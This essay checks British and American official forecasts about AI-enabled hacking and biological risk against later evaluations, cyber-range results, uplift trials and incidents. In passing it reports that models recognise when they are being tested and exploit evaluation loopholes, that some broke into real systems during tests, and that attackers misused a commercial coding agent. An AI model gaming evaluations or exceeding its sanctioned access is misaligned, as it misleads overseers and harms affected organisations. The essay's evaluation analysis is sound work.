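The choice of deadline also changes what the forecast meant. 1 January 2025 is about 14 months after publication, and 31 December is about 26. If an event has the same chance of happening each month, a 30% chance over 14 months becomes 48% over 26 months, which the British yardstick calls a "realistic possibility". A 30% chance over 26 months is only about 17% over 14 months, or "highly unlikely". Because capabilities are improving, the later months probably carry more of the risk, which would make the true difference larger.

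A later deadline makes officials look less accurate on events they called unlikely and more accurate on events they called almost certain. A checker who chose the deadline separately for each claim could therefore produce nearly any result. It is better to choose one deadline for the whole document and report how many verdicts change under the other deadlines.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they can settle a claim about capability. The order is only a rough guide, because the list mixes methods (uplift trials, cyber ranges and benchmarks) with publishers (evaluators and developers) who may use any of those methods. The ranking matters less for claims about harm, because only incident records and disclosures of real misuse can show that harm occurred.

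| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled uplift trial | A model made people better at a task | The task is usually only part of a real attack |
| Cyber range | A model can carry out linked steps of an attack by itself | A mock network may be easier than a real one |
| Evaluator's report | An outside body got the result | Often withholds methods and model names |
| Developer's own disclosure | Misuse or abilities that outsiders cannot see | The company has an interest in the story |
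| Benchmark | One model does better than another on set questions | Wears out, and may not resemble real work |
| Incident record | A particular harm occurred | A missing record means very little |

In an uplift trial, one group has an AI model and a control group does not. If the groups are otherwise alike, the model explains any difference in their results. In one such comparison, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. This result does not show whether they could carry out the protocol.

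A cyber range is a closed test network that people or AI models can practise attacking. The institute hid nine "flags", short pieces of text, at successive stages of one range, and published how models did on each of the first three in isolation. A model that captures each flag separately has not shown that it can get through the whole network, so a checker needs to know whether the testers measured separate flags or the whole attack.

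Failures in tests are weaker evidence than successes. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. They acknowledge that they may underestimate what models can do, partly because they often cannot retrain the models. Successes can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by OECD.AI, also warns of inflated results and unrealistic test settings.

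Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models answer nearly everything correctly, and public questions may end up in training data. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the UK AI Security Institute saw the gap narrow between models with basic tools and those with the best tools. It couldn't tell whether better tools had stopped helping or scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference. A high score on a benchmark settles a 2023 forecast that named it, but not a broader claim about the skill the benchmark was supposed to represent.

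Developers know things that nobody else does, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models, and a day after its announcement it corrected an error about the speed of the attack. In the same post it argued that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence, so it had some reason to make those abilities sound impressive. But a company gains little from admitting that spies used its product, so the admission itself is more believable than the language used to describe the attack. Companies' counts of misuse are less useful because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes, they are biased by how much each company invests in detection. A company that looks harder will probably report more.

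Incident databases miss far more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass through to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the remaining incidents got through each stage, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Officials may also suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons, and those cases matter most to several of the forecasts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

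Rising totals of reported incidents are not much more reliable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data typically reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. Public attention to AI increases reporting, while familiar kinds of incident stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that under-reporting probably far outweighs the effect of attention. Incident records can therefore confirm that a predicted harm occurred, but the absence of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that officials were right to call a harm unlikely.

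### Warnings that change the outcome

Metaculus tries to avoid questions where the forecast itself could affect the result. Officials who write threat assessments can't avoid this, because they want people to act on their warnings. Suppose they had warned that novices would probably use chatbots to attempt a biological attack by the end of 2025, and no such attempt came to light. The warning may have been wrong, or the safeguards that companies added that year may have worked.

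Tests with the safeguards off can help separate these explanations. If the unprotected model gives novices little help, the safeguards cannot explain the absence of attacks, and the warning was too strong. If it gives them a lot of help, the safeguards may have prevented attacks, or nobody may have tried one. Open-weight models of similar ability offer another comparison, because users can easily remove their safeguards.

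A checker should credit a warning with preventing harm only if somebody took a specific measure in response, before the harm was due, and there is some evidence that the measure had an effect. Otherwise any false alarm could be explained away as a warning that worked. Even then, it is best to score the claim as not having come true and describe the measure beside the score, because adjusting the score would mean guessing what would have happened without the measure. Warnings can also increase the number of recorded cases, because people who have heard that AI will increase cyber attacks may look for AI in attacks they would once have recorded without mentioning it.

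### Hindsight

Knowing how AI turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was in 2023. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Richards Heuer, CIA, 1999) describes experiments in which people read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four outcomes. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Across six such experiments with 547 people, believing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its perceived probability. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result made little difference, and briefing them on the bias did not eliminate it.

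The size of hindsight bias is less certain than Heuer's account suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication with 890 people in 2021 and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of papers have studied the bias, so two failures are little reason to dismiss it, but a checker shouldn't assume that it always doubles a probability.

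Hindsight can affect the rule for judging a claim as well as the verdict. Someone who knows about the September 2025 espionage campaign can easily, without noticing, define "fully automate" so that the campaign just meets or just misses the definition. The remedy is to write every rule from the official text alone and publish the rules with a date before looking for evidence. Since nobody can forget the past three years, it also helps to have one person write the rules and others judge the evidence without seeing the official probability or the source document, so they cannot tell which verdict would make the officials look good.

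*Assessing Kurzweil* shows a simple version of this with predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. The organisers split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order. Nine of the 18 volunteers took part. Independent raters were useful because Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions proved very inaccurate. But raters can still read the same words differently. A discussion of the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that "X is Y" might mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Raters therefore need the resolution rule as well as the original sentence.

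Heuer also suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the information available at the time. For the hacking judgement, a checker who thinks officials should have foreseen rapid progress could imagine that AI agents were still getting stuck in loops at the end of 2025. If that outcome would have seemed just as obvious in retrospect, the evidence available in October 2023 probably supported either result.

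## Checking the UK's cyber assessments, 2023 to 2026

British officials have published four sets of judgements about AI and hacking since October 2023. Most of those whose deadlines have passed were right. In May 2025, the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". That judgement now looks the most doubtful, because AI models have since done much of what the NCSC thought unlikely, though only in tests.

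The table gives the official range for each judgement and a verdict as of early December 2026. It separates what models could do from what attackers did, because models have changed much faster than reported attacks have.

| Published | Judgement | Official term | What models could do | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Not in time | No known case |
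| October 2023 | Criminals are less likely to succeed in creating novel malware | None | – | Too vague to score |
| January 2024 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks by January 2026 | Almost certain, 95–100% | – | Probably true, but AI's part is hard to show |
| January 2024 | AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective | Almost certain, 95–100% | True | True |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely, 25–35% | – | No known case |
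| January 2024 | Sophisticated uses stay with skilled, well-resourced attackers | Highly likely, 80–90% | – | Doubtful |
| January 2024 | AI makes it harder to patch known flaws in time | Highly likely, 80–90% | True | Probably true |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely, 25–35% | Nearly, and arguably already | No known case |
| May 2025 | Vulnerability research is the most significant development | Highly likely, 80–90% | True so far | Not yet visible |
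| November 2026 | States routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | – | Open |
| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely, 80–90% | – | Open |

### October 2023: automated hacking and novel malware

The best evidence on whether AI had fully automated hacking by 2025 comes from the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the model starts with a foothold inside the network, so it does not have to break in from outside. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) puts the first completion by a publicly released model no earlier than April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*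 (2026) identifies that model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was more than three months after the end of 2025, so officials were right on any reading of "by 2025". A developer could have had an equally good model earlier and kept it private, but there is no public sign of one.

The closest thing to a counterexample is the espionage campaign against about thirty organisations that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The spies got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* likewise says the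 spies automated "most elements" of their attacks, and quotes the second *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that AI could not yet carry out attacks entirely by itself. The campaign was a serious warning, but it did not contradict the officials' assessment, which was about fully automated attacks.

A single correct forecast cannot show that 30% was the right probability. Still, something close to the event happened within about four months of the latest deadline, so the event plausibly had a fair chance of happening in time. In hindsight, "unlikely" seems a better judgement than "remote chance" would have been, even though "remote chance" would have scored slightly better.

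In the same paper, the UK government judged technological progress unlikely to slow in the period to 2025, and noted that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations". That forecast also appears to have been right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged in late 2024, and AISI measured very rapid gains in hacking ability from then on.

The judgement that criminals were "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware than in other crimes is harder to check. Anthropic has described a case from 2025 that may count against it, in which a criminal, apparently with limited technical skill, used its coding tool to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The AI searched for ways into company networks, stole data and developed malware meant to avoid detection. It also wrote ransom notes, some demanding as much as $500,000. Officials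 never defined "novel", so it is unclear whether this malware qualifies. Even if it does, one success does not refute a comparison, and criminals may well have had far more success with AI-written phishing emails. It is fairest to leave this judgement unscored and describe the case beside it.

### January 2024: who would benefit, and at what

In making its January 2024 forecasts, the NCSC assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the next two years. It warned that a breakthrough could matter most for malware and for "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed and probably does not know about. Reasoning models were a large advance, but they did not meet the NCSC's definition because they had not transformed society by January 2026. The assumption therefore seems to have held, so it would be too generous to excuse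 any wrong forecasts by saying that it failed. Mythos Preview would be a harder case, but AISI reported its results about three months after the period ended.

The NCSC judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. It did not define these uses but gave the example of highly capable states generating advanced malware. The spies and the extortionist that Anthropic caught were active in 2025, so the judgement held on the public evidence. That evidence is thin, because states don't disclose how they hack and few people outside the AI companies could have seen such uses in 2024.

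A related judgement was less accurate. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and plenty of resources would manage the more sophisticated uses. It also wrote that training AI on quality data would "remain crucial" up to 2025. The spies and the extortionist did not have to train a model, because they used an ordinary commercial product that Anthropic had already trained. The spies presumably had expertise and resources anyway, but the extortionist seems to have had little of either, so the judgement was wrong if extorting 17 organisations counts as a sophisticated use.

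The NCSC had partly allowed for this, seeing a realistic possibility (40% to 50%) that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. By May 2025 it had gone further, judging that most groups would almost certainly rely on commercial and open-source models, while only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

Here is the January 2024 table of expected uplift in full. Its grades rise from minimal through moderate and plain "uplift" to significant.

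| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from low base |
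| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration (taking data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The grades have no figures, so a checker can only test their order. The NCSC expected AI to help most with deceiving people and handling stolen data, and least with moving through a network after breaking in. This order appears to have been about right for most of the period. "The Last Ones" mainly tests what a model can do once inside a network, and no public model completed it until after the two years were over.

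The "none" entry for novices moving through a network now looks the worst. In the extortion case, the AI got into company networks and collected login details for someone who apparently could not easily have done so alone. This single case, reported by the company whose model was involved, does not show that novices in general gained much, but even a few exceptions would count against a forecast of no uplift at all.

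The row on tools conflicts with the text. In the table, novices get moderate uplift in malware and exploits, while organised criminals get only minimal uplift. A few paragraphs later, the NCSC judged it highly likely that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement would be confined to attackers who were already capable. The note "from low base" does not resolve the conflict, because the text leaves little room for novices to improve at all. A checker who picked whichever version turned out better would give the NCSC credit whatever happened. It is safer to leave this row unscored and report the contradiction.

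Several of the less dramatic judgements held. The NCSC said AI would almost certainly make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, and in May 2025 it judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for both. It also thought AI was highly likely to make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers exploit them, and by May 2025 the time between disclosure and exploitation had "shrunk to days". It is unclear how much AI contributed, because that time was already falling in January 2024.

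The NCSC also said the threat would come from improved versions of existing techniques, which fits later incident figures. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with familiar methods, namely attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services.

The headline judgement, that AI would almost certainly increase both the number and the impact of attacks, is difficult to check. The NCSC wrote that increases in volume, complexity and impact "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI", but by that test a rise from any cause, including a rise in the number of criminals, would confirm the forecast. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant,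 but these totals do not show how often AI made a difference. The judgement is probably true, mostly because it would be strange if attackers had gained nothing from such a useful tool, but the public evidence for it is weak.

### May 2025: fully automated attacks

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that, to 2027, "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely (25–35%) and that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". It also called technical surprise "likely", so the 25–35% should already include the chance of one, and a surprise would not excuse a wrong forecast. "To 2027", like "by 2025", could mean the start or the end of the year, so the deadline is either a few weeks away or a year later.

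Models progressed quickly on AISI's ranges after the first completion in April 2026. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The models carried out these full attacks without human help, but on small, undefended networks with the first break-in already done, so few people would call the attacks "end-to-end" or "advanced".

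AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, was a much better test of the judgement. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped to review its security design. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research parts and many of the protections that a careful company would use. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it. The models started with access to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no further help.

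AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had tested three OpenAI models released between July and November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies. Both successful models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

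GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve independent runs, so one can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. That is well above the five-in-ten threshold in the resolution rule suggested earlier for the October 2023 judgement. Every run attacked the same network, so the 78% figure may not hold for other networks. One run on each of twelve different networks would have been more informative about that.

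AISI listed many other limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in defences, which did not work well in the simulation. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved them.

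Whether the May 2025 judgement has failed depends mainly on what counts as an "end-to-end" attack. The attack was fully automated, and it surely counts as advanced because it involved research that produced new techniques. It is less clear that it was end-to-end. Real attackers usually want to steal something or shut something down, ideally unnoticed, and AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. Someone who thinks an attack ends with control of the network would already mark the judgement wrong, for a squared error of 0.49, while someone who requires the whole operation would not mark it wrong yet. No attackers have been publicly reported running an advanced attack without human involvement, though models did break into real organisations' systems by accident during tests in 2026.

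The sentence about skilled attackers has turned out less accurate than the judgement it was meant to explain. The NCSC said without qualification that they would "need" to stay involved. Nobody was involved in the Zero Energy runs after the start, so that need has at least partly gone, even if attackers still choose to stay involved.

### AISI's doubling times as forecasts

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. For each task, it measures or estimates how long a human expert would take. It uses a model's success rates to work out the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. This is a stricter version of the usual 50% time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period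 since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI warned that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Treating the doubling times as forecasts is therefore a little unfair to AISI. But it produces them to help governments prepare, and it is difficult to prepare with a trend without projecting it forward. If H₀ is the horizon now and d is the doubling time in months, the projected horizon after t months is

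H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in one year and about 34-fold in two.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to a full working day's task of eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, a model would have reached eight hours reliably around the end of 2028 at the November rate (39 months), or in the summer of 2027 at the February rate (23 months). By mid-2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks estimated at over eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

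Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon of eight hours, and experts had timed only some of them. AISI had human timings for just over a third of the whole set and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day at hacking, so the starting point may be too low. These problems could move the dates by months but could hardly explain errors of one and two years. AISI's figures summarized the past carefully but were serious underestimates as forecasts.

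AISI had recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that no single model was responsible for the past trend, but it is not a margin of error for a forecast, because it doesn't measure whether the trend would continue. The research organisation METR independently reached a similar estimate of 4.2 months for software tasks, but it used many of the same models, so its estimate could not have been used to predict a change either.

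AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Zero Energy makes an isolated jump less likely, though performance on one range cannot be converted into a time horizon. The old tasks no longer help much to settle the question. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable. Without this limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

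### Flaws found and flaws exploited

The NCSC also judged in May 2025 that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software and ways to exploit them. This was probably its best prediction. Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a November 2026 speech that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. A British government trial of AI on its own networks, planned to last four weeks, was extended to live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

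ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes two critical flaws, found with the help of AI, in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. In theory, attackers could have used them to take control of web servers without a password, and governments and companies had to rush out security updates.

Attacks have not increased in line with AI's cyber capabilities. In June 2026, security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence, adding: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Three months later, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that patches had reached record numbers but attacks had not risen comparably. In November, experts still had not observed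 such a rise.

There are several possible reasons, and it is not yet clear from the evidence which are right. Software makers have been using AI to find their own flaws, and some of the strongest models were available only to selected users. Attackers may also not need new flaws. The NCSC noted in November that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which victims had not installed an available patch. Attackers may also be slow to adopt new tools, and victims slow to discover break-ins. If these delays are the explanation, the present calm is not very reassuring, since every patch also shows attackers where the old flaw was.

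The NCSC would seem to have underestimated AI in May 2025, at least on automation, if we considered only test results, but its caution would seem justified and the Five Eyes warning premature if we considered only recorded attacks. The Five Eyes did not specify how many months they meant or what would count as a transformation, so their warning can't be marked wrong, but it should not get credit based on patches alone.

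NCSC officials have not been entirely consistent about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so AI-enabled attacks would likely grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. Six weeks later, the NCSC said in its annual report that it believed the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems under attack. Both could be right if attackers gain first and defenders catch up. But neither prediction has a timeframe, so almost any outcome would fit one or the other.

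### November and December 2026: the forecasts to 2028

The NCSC published its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* in November 2026, alongside the annual report. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand existing techniques, rather than hand entire attacks to autonomous systems. Its expectations in January 2024 and May 2025 were similar. According to ABC News, officials also thought attackers were more likely to use AI to improve existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities.

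In May 2025 the NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated attacks. Its November expectation is about what attackers will mostly do, so it could be right even if such attacks are possible and a few groups use them. A criminal who makes good money from stolen passwords, for example, has no particular reason to switch. The November wording therefore neither confirms nor withdraws the May judgement, and a checker should score the two separately.

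The assessment forecasts that China, Russia and other states will highly likely use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. This looks fairly safe, since the NCSC thought in January 2024 that states were already using AI to some degree. The only difficult part is whether that use becomes routine, which outsiders will probably have to rely on the NCSC to judge. They will probably also have to rely on it to confirm the statement in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations. In June, Horne had predicted more specifically that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

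The annual report's forecast about ransomware is more useful because it could more easily turn out false. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. A checker should decide now what "AI-powered malware" means. The forecast may come true almost unnoticed if the term covers any malicious program that an AI helped to write, but it is much bolder if the program has to query a model while it runs. The checker should also decide whether an attack on a minor supplier to a hospital or power company counts as an attack on critical national infrastructure.

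Press coverage can change the probability given in an assessment. ABC News wrote in its headline that the UK "will face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, and in its first sentence that it "will likely face" them. The NCSC called its ransomware forecast "highly likely", which is less certain than the headline but more certain than the first sentence.

Four weeks after the assessment, the NCSC responded to AISI's Zero Energy results with a stronger statement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and said that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. That includes the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can already reliably break into every well-defended organisation.

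The NCSC was less definite about ordinary companies. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those without basic protections, although defenders could likely detect the attacks. This judgement is closer than the Zero Energy result to what most readers would want to know, but it can't be scored because "possible" is not on the official scale and "a proportion" could be almost any number.

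In the same post, the NCSC said that open-weight models will likely reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, reasoning that they trail the leading models by four to six months. If that lag holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027. That is more than half a year before the end of 2027, so "likely" seems rather cautious, unless the NCSC expects the lag to grow. A suitable test of the forecast would be whether an open-weight model solves Zero Energy, or a range of similar difficulty, in at least half of its attempts by 31 December 2027.

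## Checking the biology and chemistry assessments

Testers can check whether a model can break into a network by building one and letting the model try, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological or chemical weapon. The evidence comes instead from exams, laboratory exercises with harmless materials and companies' judgements about their own models. Officials also made fewer firm forecasts about biology and chemistry than about hacking. They were right that physical obstacles would still matter in 2025, but they said much less about how quickly models would gain expert knowledge. Models gained that knowledge sooner than the officials' wording suggested.

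### What officials said

In its October 2023 discussion paper, the UK government called the effect of existing AI on biological and chemical risks "still limited". It thought near-future models could increase "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve either medicine or weapons. Officials thought existing models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments" and that later ones would likely know more and plan better. They could not say whether a model added anything to a web search, because no study had yet compared the two. They also saw significant barriers to novel laboratory work, though advances in AI and laboratory automation could lower some of them.

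The UK government's analysts were more specific in Annex B, writing that violent non-state groups could use generative AI to assemble knowledge about attacks, including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Other barriers would persist, such as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from instructions. They added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up. They judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025. They also saw a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up biotechnology and several other fields by then, but thought any resulting rise in risk would likely come later.

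President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to MeriTalk, the department's weapons of mass destruction office completed the 24-page report in late April 2024, but the department did not release it until June. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes officials' warning that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that officials still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, but worried that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

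The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) comes from an expert committee that advises the American government but is not part of it. The committee mostly studied specialised tools trained on biological data, not chatbots. It found that these tools could already design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It also thought the tools did not necessarily make designs easier to produce physically. The committee recommended "if-then" rules instead of making forecasts. For example, if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself, officials should assess the risk that someone would use it to develop a weapon.

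The table lists the statements in these four documents that come closest to testable claims.

| Document | Statement | Official term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, October 2023 | Current AI has a limited effect on biological and chemical risks | None; describes the present | Supported by early trials |
| Discussion paper, October 2023 | Near-future models have the potential to increase dual-use capability | None | True, but too vague to score |
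| Annex B, October 2023 | Supply chains remain an impediment to 2025 | Almost certain, 95–100% | True |
| Annex B, October 2023 | Generative AI speeds up fields such as biotechnology to 2025 | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Probably true |
| Annex B, October 2023 | The resulting increase in risk comes after 2025 | Likely, 55–75% | No agreed way to measure it |
| DHS report, April 2024 | Wide access to AI creates new risks of attack | None; "may" | Too vague to score |
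| Life sciences report, March 2025 | No AI tool can design a virus from scratch | None; describes the present | Doubtful for viruses that infect bacteria |

At 97.5%, the supply chain judgement has a squared error of only 0.0006, but it was very likely to hold because an impediment can shrink a great deal and still be an impediment. Officials gave no figure for how much AI would reduce the obstacles, which would have been more useful. The biotechnology judgement probably came true but scored worse, because a 45% forecast of something that happens has a squared error of 0.30. Neither score is strong evidence of whether officials understood the danger, so the later measurements matter more here.

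### Answering questions about biology

Researchers began comparing AI with web search a few months after the discussion paper. In January 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each reported on whether chatbots helped people write plans for a biological attack, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. "Limited" was therefore a fair description of the models available to officials in 2023.

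It was soon out of date as a description of what models knew. The UK AI Security Institute has a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models first beat that score at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. In mid-2024, models overtook experts at laboratory troubleshooting (working out why an experiment has failed). Progress on these tests was somewhat slower in chemistry. The large public trials have all been in biology, so there is less evidence about chemical weapons.

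The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). About a year and a half earlier, British officials had credited models with "some ability" at such work. The officials correctly expected improvement, but a minister who read their discussion paper would hardly have expected models to outscore nearly all the specialists by spring 2025.

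The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of non-experts writing laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) suggests that AI helps even people who may not know what to ask it. Their task was to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and the odds of success were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI as in the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this odds ratio would imply about 54% in the AI group, which is less than 4.7 times the rate but still a large effect. The bottom of the interval would imply about 41%.

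In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one longer task, either with models or without them. Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

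The models alone often did better than novices using them. Many novices evidently either didn't get the best available answers or got them and changed them. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. These results leave little doubt that by 2025 AI provided some benefit beyond a web search, at least for written work.

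### Doing the laboratory work

The strongest evidence about physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

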